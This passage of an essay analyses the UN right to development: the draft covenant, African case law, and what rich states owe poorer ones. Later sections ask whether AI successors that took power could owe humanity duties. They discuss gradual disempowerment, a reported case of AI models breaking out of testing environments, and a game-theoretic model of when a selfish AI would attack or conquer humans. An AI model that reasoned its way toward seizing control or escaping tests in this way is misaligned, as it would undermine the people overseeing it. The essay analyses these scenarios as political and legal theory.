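The draft covenant that Akram submitted would extend the right beyond Africa and give states treaty duties both at home and towards other countries. Its supervisory system is much weaker than the African one.

Article 21 of the draft would require states to set up legal frameworks for assessing how their laws, policies and international agreements affect the right, both before and while these are in force. Article 22 would require them to collect statistics, broken down where appropriate, to identify obstacles to development. These duties would suit a court well, because judges can check whether a government carried out an assessment without deciding what the ideal policy would have been.

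The draft creates no court. Article 26 sets up a Conference of States Parties, an annual meeting of the governments that have joined. It would examine states' reports on their own performance and make recommendations. The reports are voluntary, unlike those that states must submit under the two covenants of 1966, so a government that wants to hide its record could choose not to submit one.

Under article 28, the Conference would set up an "implementation mechanism" of independent experts, which must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". The experts would comment on reports the Conference referred to them and review obstacles at its request. Individuals and peoples, as holders of the right, could also ask the experts to comment on a situation in which states had harmed their development by failing in the duty to cooperate.

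Mussi explains that this is not a complaints procedure, because the experts would not decide whether a request was admissible, hear both sides or find that a state had violated the treaty. The request must also concern international cooperation, so a community like the Endorois could not use it against its own government for an eviction. However, the drafters deliberately wrote "States" and not "States Parties", which would let the experts comment on countries that had never joined. A people could therefore name a rich country that had rejected the treaty. Mussi doubts that many could use the procedure in practice, because people would struggle to tell how a failure of cooperation between states had affected them.

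Neither body could order a state to pay compensation, return land, change a law or increase its aid. Under article 36, states could take a dispute with each other to the International Court of Justice, whose judgments bind the parties, but only if both sides agreed. A state with a weak case would have good reason to refuse. Any state could also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

The drafters left room for stronger enforcement. Under article 27, the Conference could adopt protocols, which are additional treaties that bind only the states that accept them. A protocol could create a proper complaints procedure. The covenant on economic and social rights is a precedent. States adopted it in 1966 without a complaints procedure and added one in 2008.

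The commentary on the draft defends the softer approach on the grounds that it adds something existing complaints bodies do not offer. That defense is reasonable if the main obstacle is that governments lack advice on what to do, but this was not Kenya's main problem after 2022.

### Which parts judges have enforced

Judges have had least trouble with the procedural part of the right. They can establish whether officials consulted a community before taking its land, whether its members understood what they were agreeing to, and whether they could have refused. Judges have also protected people's existing land and resources and, in the Endorois case, recognised a right to share in the profits when others use them. Enforcement has been less reliable, and both Kenyan communities won their cases but then struggled to obtain what they were awarded.

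No ruling has enforced the promise of constant improvement by itself. The successful claimants had all suffered some definite loss, while the Cameroonian claimants, who mainly wanted a larger share of investment, lost on article 22. The African cases would therefore be a good model for a claim if AI successors seized human territory, but humanity would have no successful case to cite if the successors left people comfortable and stopped investing in human progress.

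No ruling has enforced a duty of rich states to assist poorer ones, either. The collective duty in article 22 of the African Charter could cover assistance, but the African Commission cannot hear complaints against rich countries that never joined the treaty. The Commission did apply article 22 across borders in a case against three poor countries that had invaded a fourth, and it asked them to withdraw and repair the damage.

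## What do richer states owe poorer ones?

Courts have not enforced a duty of assistance, partly because states have never agreed on what rich countries owe. Diplomats use the single phrase "duty to cooperate" for at least three duties: not to obstruct another people's development, to reform shared rules on trade, debt and finance, and to transfer resources.

If a landlocked country lives by exporting copper, a richer neighbour would obstruct its development by closing the railway to the coast to force a change of government. Even if the railway stays open, the shared rules might be unfair. For example, importing countries may charge higher tariffs on copper wire than on raw copper, which discourages the exporter from building its own factories. The neighbour might also owe the country money or engineers for a second railway.

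A state can stop obstructing others on its own, often at little expense. Changing trade rules takes other states' agreement, so a duty of reform can only require a state to make proposals, negotiate in good faith and not block what others agree on. A state can also transfer resources on its own, but someone has to decide how much it owes and how to divide the cost among several dozen rich countries.

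### What the 1986 text commits states to

The 1986 Declaration most firmly supports a duty not to obstruct development, though this duty is an easy inference from the text rather than an explicit rule. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development", and a state that must help remove obstacles can hardly be free to create them. The Declaration also recognizes peoples' full sovereignty over their natural wealth.

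Article 4 of the Declaration on the Right to Development gives states a duty to formulate international development policies. Under article 3, they "should" also act to promote a new international economic order. A government could formulate a policy that left every tariff unchanged, so the article 4 duty requires action more than any particular result.

Transfers have the weakest basis. In article 4 of the Declaration on the Right to Development, the General Assembly called international cooperation "essential" in providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities". It didn't say that any state has a duty to provide them, and help can be essential without any particular state owing it.

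### Four grounds for the duties

Global Issues describes two children born in the same year, one in a country with good schools and fair elections and the other in a country ruined by war or corruption. It reports that the UN considers the gap between their prospects a violation of the right to development. The gap alone doesn't establish who has to close it, but supporters of the right have offered at least four reasons why the duty falls on richer states.

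The oldest reason is repair for colonial injustice, which M'Baye relied on in the 1970s. It is strong where a particular state did a particular harm, but it doesn't match present need very well. South Korea was a colony and is now rich, while Nepal is poor although no empire colonised it. Finland had no overseas colonies, so on this ground alone it might owe nothing. Governments that invoke history today often ask for something other than money. In October 2024, for example, South Africa's delegate argued that historically exploited nations have the right to choose their own path of development without outside interference that harms their interests, according to Global Policy UN Watch.

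Rich states are also able to help. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference. This argument directly supports transfers, and it applies to Finland too. However, it is open to Donnelly's objection that an action can be right without anyone having a right to it. Many countries are also rich enough to help. Until they agree on how much each should give, each can say that another should go first, and no poor country can say which of them has wronged it.

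A third argument is that rich states gain from an unjust order that they uphold. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge pointed out that whoever seizes power in a poor country can usually sell its oil and borrow in its name. A dictator may spend the loans on weapons and flee, leaving the people he oppressed to repay the money. Rich countries buy the oil, make the loans and defend the rules that allow both. Pogge argues that these countries harm the poor as well as failing to help them, so even someone who denies any duty to help strangers should accept that they must stop and pay compensation.

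Mathias Risse, another philosopher, asked what baseline the harm should be measured against. In *How Does the Global Order Harm the Poor?* (2005), he argued that people in poor countries live longer and better than their ancestors did two centuries ago, and that nobody can say how they would have fared under a different order. A defender of Pogge could answer that a slaveholder whose slaves eat better every year is still harming them. That seems right, so past poverty is the wrong baseline. But without some estimate of how people would have fared under a fairer order, nobody can calculate what richer states owe.

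China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026) reports that the UN official Claudia Fuentes Julio, speaking at an anniversary event on 30 October 2026, said developing countries face disproportionately high borrowing costs and have limited influence over international economic decisions. Both may be unfair, but the limited influence is better evidence of injustice. Lenders charge some governments more because they are more likely to default, but that doesn't explain why those governments should have so little say over the rules.

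The fourth ground is the pledge to cooperate in the UN Charter. Kanade, who led the drafting of the covenant, told the Assembly's Third Committee in 2024 that states which treat cooperation as optional are disputing the Charter itself. The pledge does bind them, but it is vague. Because it is the only one of the four grounds that depends on a promise, it would also be the hardest to extend to AI successors.

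### Sengupta's development compact

Sengupta proposed the development compact to turn the general duty to help into a definite one. Thorvald Stoltenberg, then Norway's foreign minister, had suggested something similar in the late 1980s.

1. A developing country volunteers. After consulting the people affected, it draws up a programme to realise a few basic rights.
2. It commits itself to the necessary laws and spending and to respecting civil and political rights. A national human rights commission monitors whether it does so.
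3. A support group of donor governments and international agencies examines the programme, estimates its cost and agrees who will pay for what.
4. The country pays what it can, and existing aid and loans cover part of the rest. Any remaining cost falls on a fund to which rich countries have pledged money in advance.
5. If the country keeps its side of the bargain, the donors have to pay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme costs $1 billion a year. The government can raise $600 million in taxes, and existing aid and loans supply $250 million, which leaves a gap of $150 million. A donor that had agreed to cover a fifth of such gaps would owe $30 million. The compact thus adds an amount, a debtor and a condition for payment to Singer's argument, so the poor country could say exactly who had failed it and by how much.

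Donors have long attached conditions to aid, and the compact has conditions too. But under the compact, the country is meant to design the programme itself, and the donors are meant to be bound as well, whereas an ordinary donor can decide after an election to spend the money at home.

The two sides would still not be equal. Donors would sit in the group that examines the programme, so they could probably bring back many of their old conditions. Some developing countries object even to conditions about human rights. Egypt's delegate argued in 2024 that states should not use such conditions to keep developing countries from getting finance. If a donor refused to pay, the poor country's main sanction would be to abandon its own programme, which would hurt its people. People whose government abused them would also lose, because their country would not qualify.

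States never set up Sengupta's fund, but the compact is still the clearest account of how a claim to assistance could work, because each side's duty depends on something the other side can check.

### Articles 8 to 15 of the draft covenant

The draft treaty instead lists many duties for rich and poor states alike, without specifying amounts. Article 8 of the draft that Akram submitted repeats the 1986 duty to cooperate in ensuring development and eliminating obstacles to it. States would also undertake not to impair one another's choice of national development priorities, including through aid, trade and investment. A donor that made a loan conditional on the sale of a country's water company might breach this duty, although the donor could reply that the borrower was free to refuse.

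Article 10 contains the duty not to obstruct. States must refrain from conduct that impairs the right to development or another state's ability to fulfil it. They must not knowingly help or coerce another state to commit a breach. They also may not use an international organisation to do what the treaty forbids them to do themselves. This last rule applies only when a state acts to get around its obligations, so a government that voted for harsh loan terms at the International Monetary Fund could say that it thought the terms were sound.

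Under article 11, states would have to protect the right against others, including companies. If a mining company from a rich country poisoned a river in a poor one, the rich country would have to take "necessary, appropriate and reasonable" measures to stop it. The duty covers only those the state is in a position to regulate, but it could matter a great deal, since many large mining and oil companies have their headquarters in rich countries.

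Article 12 requires states to enhance the right progressively, which allows them time, and this duty extends to "international assistance and cooperation". But the same article provides that this allowance does not weaken the duties in articles 10 and 11. A state could therefore plead that it needs more time to build clinics or fund them abroad, but not to stop obstructing its neighbours.

Article 13, on cooperation, is the longest in the draft. States must take "deliberate, concrete and targeted steps", including steps to mobilise the money and technology that developing countries need to meet their own obligations. After this strong opening, most of the specific items have a qualification:

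- States are to *encourage* development aid, in part by carrying out "any existing commitments".
- They are to help with debt relief and restructuring "as appropriate".
- They are to transfer clean technology on favourable terms "as mutually agreed".
- They are to give developing countries special treatment in trade "as defined in applicable trade and investment agreements".
- They are to ensure that developing countries have a greater voice in international financial institutions, though no share of the votes is specified.

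The trade clause adds the least, because it refers a poor country back to the agreements it wanted to change. In a United Nations transcript of a 2026 Expert Mechanism session, Kanade calls the obligation in article 13 one of "best endeavor", with no benchmarks or quantified targets. He says Colombia had asked whether it was an obligation of conduct or of result. A surgeon normally has an obligation of conduct, to operate competently, while a builder who contracts to put up a bridge has an obligation of result. Kanade answered that international lawyers had rejected the distinction when they codified the rules on state responsibility, and that what cooperation requires depends on the case. A state that coerces another has plainly failed to cooperate, but when many states fail to agree on new patent rules, it is much harder to say which of them is at fault.

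His example was the COVID-19 pandemic. Developing countries wanted the World Trade Organization to suspend some of its intellectual property rules, and the members took 20 months to agree to a temporary suspension. The delay probably obstructed some countries' development, but no government caused it alone.

Under Article 14, a state violates the right to development if it uses economic or political measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights "in violation of" sovereign equality, freedom of consent or other international law. Kanade traces the wording to a 1970 Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states. The article leaves open which sanctions are unlawful, which is most of what states argue about, even though it sounds like a ban on sanctions.

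States argue bitterly over unilateral sanctions. On 1 October 2026, China's ambassador Fu Cong spoke against them for 28 countries, including Russia and Iran, both under heavy Western sanctions. In People's Daily Online's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026), he blames such measures for threatening food, energy and financial security, mainly in developing countries. Two years earlier, the Third Committee had approved a resolution against them by 127 votes to 55. According to United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 11 Draft Resolutions*, opponents argued that sanctions are a legitimate way to hold governments accountable for human rights abuses, and that they spare food and medicine. Either side can be right, depending on the case. Freezing one general's bank account hardly obstructs a people's development, but cutting a whole country off from the international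 banking system may well do so, even if food is formally exempt.

Article 15 is the closest the draft treaty comes to recognising a debt for colonialism. It says developing countries may need special measures because of "historical injustices", among other disadvantages. These could include preferential terms on trade and finance, special funds and direct assistance. But the measures are to come through "mutually agreed" instruments, and only "as appropriate", so a former colonial power could accept the whole article and still refuse every specific measure. These qualifications are understandable, since few rich countries would sign a treaty that let others decide what they owe, but they leave poor countries with only a right to ask for help.

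These articles also mostly treat the poorer party as a state. At the 2026 session, a speaker from a human rights group on Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule, said the islanders have limited influence over their own development. They have no government of their own that could negotiate "mutually agreed" terms with a richer state.

### Objections and replies

The United States voted against the annual resolution on the right to development in November 2024. Its delegate argued that the resolution placed development above human rights, and that the right had no agreed international meaning and did not appear in any of the core UN human rights treaties. The objection about meaning is fair, because governments and lawyers read the 1986 declaration differently. But it is also somewhat circular, because one purpose of a treaty would be to settle the meaning, and the United States doesn't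 want a treaty.

Hungary, speaking for the European Union at the same meeting, said that many questions about the treaty's substance and form were still open. At the 2026 session an EU delegate was more specific, and complained of being "cast in the role of a villain". She said that the 1986 Declaration had dealt with domestic matters such as equality, social reform and public participation, whereas the draft covenant puts much more weight on the duty to cooperate. The length of article 13 supports her point about emphasis. But the Declaration already included international duties, and the new draft also has articles on women's equality, Indigenous Peoples and corruption that concern a state's conduct at home.

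New Zealand, also speaking for Switzerland, said that states are mainly responsible for their own citizens' development and that a new treaty was not an appropriate way to make progress. Chile abstained, saying that a strong treaty needs broad agreement and a clear definition of the right, and that only a few voices had been heard in the negotiations. In 2026 Mexico raised concerns about duplicating existing treaties and about vague clauses that might make states legally responsible for breaches they could not have foreseen. Neither Chile nor Mexico is a wealthy Western donor, so the dispute is not simply between rich and poor countries.

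Supporters have answered most of these points. Cuba presented the 2024 resolution for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and called the existence of the right "undeniable and unequivocal". Akram blamed the shortage of voices on Northern governments that had stayed out of the drafting. He said the EU sent written comments only when the text was nearly finished.

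Kanade denied that the treaty would place development above other rights, and he is clearly right on the wording of article 6. In his example, a government could not call a water pipeline an advance in development if it had seized the land for it from poor farmers without consulting or compensating them.

Kanade tried to calm fears about liability by insisting that the drafters had created no new obligations and had taken their language from existing agreements. Diane Desierto, a law professor who worked on the draft, added that vague wording alone would not make a state liable. Someone would first have to establish a wrongful act, and the state would have many defences.

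These reassurances make it harder to explain why poor countries need the treaty. If every duty already exists and breaches will rarely have consequences, Mexico can reasonably ask what would change. Supporters' best answer is probably that the treaty would gather scattered promises in one place and create an annual meeting where poor countries could press rich ones to keep them. That would be useful, but much less than Uganda's delegate hoped for when she described the draft as a shift from charity to a framework that "demands equity".

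### Forty years of votes

The proposal for a treaty is nearly as old as the Declaration. Akram traces it to a 1990 UN consultation, and the Non-Aligned Movement took it up at its 1998 summit in Durban. In 2018 the Human Rights Council asked him to prepare a text. Five legal experts published a first version in January 2020 and revised it through several rounds of comments. The Council sent the revised text to the General Assembly in October 2023.

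Support in the Assembly is still large, but it has shrunk since 1986.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Declaration, General Assembly, December 1986 | 146 | 1 | 8 | 94% |
| Second resolution on the right, same day | 133 | 11 | 12 | 85% |
| Annual resolution, Third Committee, November 2024 | 129 | 25 | 30 | 70% |
| Annual resolution, General Assembly, December 2025 (reported) | 127 | 23 | 32 | 70% |

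The recent votes are better compared with the second 1986 resolution, which dealt with what the UN should do next, than with the Declaration, which was a general statement of principle. Since that resolution, votes against and abstentions have both more than doubled, though the UN also has more members now. The treaty probably explains part of the change. Chile cited the decision to send the draft to the Assembly as a reason for abstaining.

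Rich countries do not vote as a bloc, either. Global Policy UN Watch lists the EU's 2024 statement among those against, but only 25 states voted no and the EU has 27 members, so some EU governments must have abstained, stayed away or voted in favour. Cuba introduced the resolution, according to Third World Network. It called for renewed efforts to overcome the "political impasse" in the group that had discussed the treaty.

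By 2026 states disagreed even about whether to negotiate. When Akram submitted the draft in 2023, he recommended that an intergovernmental conference consider and finalize it. At the 2026 session he urged states to adopt it unchanged, in time for the fortieth anniversary, because reopening it might delay, dilute or derail it. The EU's delegate said going ahead without further discussion would be very unfortunate. Mexico was ready to negotiate and had specific comments. Akram's impatience is understandable after so many rounds, but the Council had sent the draft to New York for negotiation as well as adoption.

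His supporters could probably bring the treaty into force. Article 32 of the draft requires 20 states to join, and more than 120 regularly vote for the right to development. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined. No EU member has ever joined the UN's 1990 convention on migrant workers, whose parties are mostly countries that workers leave. Donors could easily stay out of a development treaty adopted over their objections, and poor countries would then owe duties of cooperation mainly to one another.

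The anniversary did not end the impasse. Zhang reports that at the high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, the African Group called for "meaningful operationalization" of the right. António Costa, president of the European Council, praised a fairer multilateral system and people's freedom to shape their own future. The discussion also covered newer inequalities, and allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026) mentions the digital divide and unequal access to AI. *Forty Years of the ‘Right to Development’* (Bafana, 2026) summarises the leaders' warning that the right had promised more than it had delivered.

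Two days later, foreign ministers of developing countries again called for a "just and equitable international economic order" in the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), much as their predecessors had in 1974. The Third Committee's next session was scheduled for 1 October to 20 November, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). During that session, on 30 October, Uganda's Godfrey Kwoba, speaking as chair of the Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau, was still asking states to move "from reaffirmation and words to implementation".

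### What rich countries give

The best-known measure of what rich countries should give dates from October 1970, when the UN General Assembly asked each economically advanced country to make its best efforts to give 0.7% of its national product in official aid by the middle of the decade. Most have never done so, and the United States never accepted the target. The OECD's main donor countries gave $212.1 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their combined national income, according to its preliminary figures. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark reached 0.7%. If all the donor countries had, the total would have been about $450 billion.

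Aid fell by 7.1% in real terms that year. In 2025 the OECD projected a further drop of 9 to 17%, and the United States closed its main aid agency. Under a compact like Sengupta's, a country that had met its commitments could have named the donors that owed it money. Without one, governments that lost funding for clinics could call the cuts cruel or unwise, but they had no general right to a particular sum.

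When the EU explained its position on the right to development in 2024, it said that it and its members had provided €95.9 billion in official aid the year before, 42% of the world total. Its example shows that a government can give generously while refusing a legal duty to give. China argues for the duty and gives through other channels. It reports that its Global Development Initiative has mobilised more than $23 billion for over 1,800 projects. China also counts itself as a developing country, and under the draft covenant, cooperation among developing countries only complements what the North owes. Neither the Declaration nor the draft defines which states are rich enough to have the heavier duties, so China, the world's second-largest economy, can support a strong duty to assist without clearly being subject to it.

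Debt matters as well as aid. Fuentes Julio said in October 2026 that 3.7 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing external debt than on health or education. Most of that debt rests on contracts, and a government that misses a bond payment may be sued in New York or London, a risk that donors don't face when they miss the 0.7% aid target.

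## Who would owe humanity the duties?

As long as humans control AI systems, states and companies owe the duties, because states make the rules for these systems and companies build and run them. If AI successors came to hold most power, states and companies could no longer fulfil these duties, and the successors would have to bear them. UN bodies have so far dealt only with the period of human control.

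### What UN bodies ask of states and companies

The Expert Mechanism first planned to study AI, regulation and the right to development. By the time of the UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025), the subject had become AI, cultural rights and the right to development. Klentiana Mahmutaj, who chairs the Mechanism, prepared the draft. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* records that a panel responded to it in New York on 22 April 2026. The Mechanism had asked contributors what risks AI poses to cultural rights, and whether regulating AI would protect those rights effectively. In asking the second question, the Mechanism assumed that people can regulate AI.

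The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), by the campaigning groups IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, compares AI to colonial trade, with poor countries giving up their data and buying back AI products much as colonies exported raw cotton and imported textiles. A taxi driver's knowledge of local routes loses its value once she has to follow an algorithm that learned from drivers like her. The groups want governments to treat data as a commons, and companies to disclose their training data and share revenue with the communities that supplied it.

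The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, worries more that poor countries will be left out. Its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) mentions pilot projects in India that use mobile devices to screen for tuberculosis, and voice-based diagnostic tools in Indigenous languages in Peru. It also warns about extraction, but its main requests are for technology transfer, help building capacity, and a binding global minimum set of rules for companies, which each country could supplement.

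Both submissions assign duties to states, which should regulate and share AI, and to companies, which should be open about it and pay for what they use. Neither treats an AI system as something that could owe a duty. The campaigning groups come closest to the problem humanity would face alongside AI successors when they argue that cultural self-determination includes choices about scientific and technological progress. If AI successors chose people's technology for them, people would lose that part of self-determination, even if all their languages and festivals survived.

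Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later he wrote in a letter that company self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to prevent autonomous models from getting round human safeguards. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026) connects his letter with announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken out of testing environments.

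Türk takes a loss of control seriously, but his remedy is for governments to restrain companies. Guterres has likewise insisted that AI "must always be under human control", in a speech quoted in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Officials who want to prevent succession have an understandable reason not to draft rules for what comes after it.

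### Could the draft covenant bind an AI system?

Article 11 of the draft covenant requires states to stop others from impairing the right to development. The text that Akram submitted includes among those others "agents that the State is in a position to regulate". The drafters almost certainly meant "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. But software developers now also use the word for an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, so a reader in 2026 could take the article to cover AI agents by name.

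For now, it makes little difference whether an AI system counts as an "agent". If a company's AI system disrupts a poor country's currency market, the state where the company is based must regulate the company either way, because it is a legal person. The term would matter for a system that no person or company controls. If such a system counted as an agent, Article 11 could apply when the harmful conduct happened at least partly on the state's territory, for instance in a data centre there. The article's other two conditions, on nationality and on oversight of business, mention only natural and legal persons.

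The words "in a position to regulate" are a bigger problem. If AI successors held most power, no state would be in that position, so the protection would end just when humanity needed it. But a state that can still regulate AI must take all necessary and reasonable measures, and these arguably include keeping the ability to regulate. A state that let this ability lapse would have a poor excuse for failing to regulate later. On this reading, article 11 would be most useful before succession, as a duty on states to keep control of AI.

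Articles 2(a) and 7 could apply directly to an AI system. Article 2(a) defines a legal person as any entity with its own legal personality "under domestic or international law", other than a natural person, a people or a state. Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Under article 7, all natural and legal persons have a general duty "to refrain from participating in the violation of the right to development". If a country granted an AI system legal personality, the system would have this duty.

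The definition is extremely wide. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, so on a literal reading the river must also refrain from violating the right to development. For an AI system, which can act deliberately, the result is less absurd, but it has several limits:

- The system would owe only restraint. The duties to fulfil the right and to cooperate, in articles 12 and 13, belong to states.
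- "Participating in the violation" seems to describe helping with someone else's wrong, usually a state's. It fits poorly if the AI system is the most powerful party and acts alone.
- Only states would join the treaty, so they would have to enforce article 7 through their own laws. They could not do that against successors stronger than they are.
- Successors that took power without ever receiving legal personality would fall outside article 7. They would owe something only under the looser principle in article 3 that "everyone" must respect human rights.

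Granting an AI system legal personality might also weaken the duties of the people behind it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could transfer a dangerous system to a new legal person that owned almost nothing, and refer victims' claims to it. Article 11 would limit this, because the state would still have to regulate the company.

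The drafters did not intend "legal person" to include AI systems. A UN Human Rights Council commentary on an earlier version confirms that they borrowed their wording where possible from existing texts, in which the term ordinarily means bodies such as companies and associations. Their intention does not completely settle the matter, because lawyers interpret a treaty mainly by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and the meaning of general terms can change. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua covered modern tourism. A judge could similarly extend "legal person" to AI systems, but only after some country had decided to give them that status.

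### Losing participation without a violation

Articles 7 and 11 are about conduct that violates or impairs the right. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without any obvious culprit. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not function without people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has to worry about a general strike. As AI systems take over the work, the people who run institutions need everyone else less.

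Suppose a finance ministry starts using AI to draft its budget. After a few years, ministers stop changing the drafts because their changes usually make the results worse. Meanwhile, firms replace most of their staff with AI, and the government lives on taxes from a few AI companies instead of taxes on wages. AI systems also write most of the news. Each step is reasonable, since a minister who kept rejecting better budgets would be irresponsible. Elections still take place and nobody has been evicted or censored, but voters end up with very little influence over how their country develops.

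People can normally make up for losing one kind of influence by using another, for instance by voting for limits on companies that no longer need them as workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will fail if people lose influence in the economy, politics and culture at the same time. They compare the danger to that in states that live on oil revenue, where rulers can neglect citizens because they do not need their taxes. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its example suggests that people can keep control, but only if they have strong institutions before the money arrives.

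Giving each person a capable, loyal AI adviser would help people keep their influence, but competition would still reward those who handed more decisions to AI. A firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that its army would lose to a rival's for the same reason.

The right to development is poorly suited to this kind of loss. The Endorois could point to a game reserve created in 1973 and to the officials who removed them. Voters in the example can point to no specific date and no obvious defendant. Their best argument would rest on article 8 of the draft covenant, under which states "shall ensure popular participation" in making and carrying out development policy. The 1986 Declaration contains only a recommendation that states encourage it. Because the article 8 duty is continuous, a state could breach it without any single wrongful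 decision.

A state can also breach international law through a series of acts that is wrongful taken as a whole, under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Systematic racial discrimination is a typical example. This applies only if the rule itself prohibits the pattern. Article 8 arguably does, but it lets states choose "appropriate means" of participation, so a government could hold a consultation on every AI-written budget, change nothing, and claim to have complied.

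### Would AI successors have a reason to owe anything?

Only something that can understand reasons and act on them can owe a duty, which rules out an earthquake. A company can owe duties even though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. AI successors that could make a promise, plan how to keep it and explain why they had failed would have at least the abilities that make a company a duty-bearer. There would still have to be a reason why they owed duties to humanity, and the grounds on which poor countries claim duties from rich ones apply to AI successors to varying degrees.

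Whether the successors would owe duties for past injustice depends on how they came to power. If they seized control by force or fraud, they would owe repair, which might include giving back some of that control. Later generations of AI systems could not escape this duty by arguing that they had taken nothing themselves, just as an heir cannot keep a painting that his grandfather stole.

Even if humans handed over control themselves, they might not have given informed consent. The Endorois did not, and neither would people who gave up control one budget at a time without realising that they could never reverse it. But everyone who misled them or failed to warn them might have been human, in which case the successors would have benefited from a wrong they did not commit.

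Capacity is easier to establish. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach in international law that bases each party's duties on its capacity. Its example is the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that applied the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". If this principle applied to AI successors, they would owe more than any state ever has.

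However, this approach mainly divides up a duty that the parties already share. States had accepted a common duty to deal with climate change before they argued about shares. AI successors would not have accepted any such duty, so humanity would have to rely on something like Singer's argument from the drowning child. Unlike rich countries, a single dominant AI system could not wait for another to act first, though several rival systems could. Singer's argument is most convincing for rescue, because a drowning child has a stronger claim on a passer-by than an adult who would like a better education.

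The most AI-specific reason for these duties is that AI successors would benefit from human work. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice point out that companies train models on decades of people's online conversations, cultural production and publicly funded archives. AI successors would owe their abilities to this material, at least at first, and to the people who built them. The 1986 Declaration entitles people to contribute to development and to enjoy it, so those who contributed to the successors' development could reasonably claim a share of the results.

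The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he denied that someone can throw books into your house and then demand payment for them. AI successors never asked for their training, just as children never ask for their upbringing. But the successors would be more like someone who keeps the books, reads them and makes a fortune from them. That person has a weaker case for refusing to pay, especially if the authors never agreed to give the books away.

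If this debt were a fixed sum, the successors could pay it off in a few years and owe nothing afterwards. A permanent share of their wealth, like the royalties that the African Commission recommended for the Endorois, would grow as they became richer, but they could object that human work explained less and less of that wealth as they made their own discoveries. Paying people according to the data they supplied would also be unfair to some humans, because a community with an unwritten language may have supplied almost no data and would then receive almost nothing.

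AI successors would not have made the UN Charter's pledge to cooperate, and even a successor state does not automatically inherit its predecessor's promises. Under a 1978 convention on the succession of states, a newly independent country need not keep the treaties its colonial ruler made. But a state's treaties do survive a change of government, even a revolution. If AI systems gradually took over running existing states, those states would still be legally bound, and the systems would have to carry out the states' duties or put the states in breach. A takeover through existing institutions would therefore leave humanity with better legal claims than one that abolished them, although it might also be harder to notice.

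Cooperation can also create duties because both sides gain from it. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures so much weaker than humans that they could never resist. He thought that people should treat these creatures gently out of kindness but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could have no rights or property. Humans might be in that position alongside AI successors. But Hume's view also implies that people too disabled to resist or to offer anything in return are owed only kindness. Most people reject that implication, which gives them reason to think that AI successors could owe humans justice.

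### What would make them comply

Those who owe a well-founded duty may still not perform it. Kenya lost in court and ignored most of the judgment, and rich states have resisted binding duties of assistance for forty years. AI successors would be under even less pressure to perform their duties to humanity.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a solution based on self-interest. They are concerned with capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. People could shut such a system down or change its goals, so it has a reason to disable them first, and people have the same reason to act against it. The payoffs below are invented, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

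| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Only the AI system attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Only the humans attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack earns 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both therefore attack and end up with 1, although peace would have given them 3 each.

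Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights would let humans and AI systems trade safely for many years, which would make peace worth more than victory. In the table, a side with a peaceful partner now gets 5 from peace and 4 from attacking. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. They think a bare right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little because it would not create these gains.

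This works as long as humans have something to sell and some ability to resist. A purely selfish AI system would keep the peace if

V > R − C

where V is the value of its future trade with humans, R is the value of what humans hold, and C is the cost of taking it. Suppose that V is 50, R is 80 and C is 60. Trade is worth 50 and conquest only 20, so the system trades. If AI systems then improve so much that V falls to 5 and C to 10, conquest is worth 70. Both changes come from the growth in ability that would make the systems successors in the first place.

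One reply is that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Economists call this comparative advantage. But Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that the principle does not ensure that people can live on what they earn. Horses kept some comparative advantage after tractors arrived, but most horses' work was worth less than their feed.

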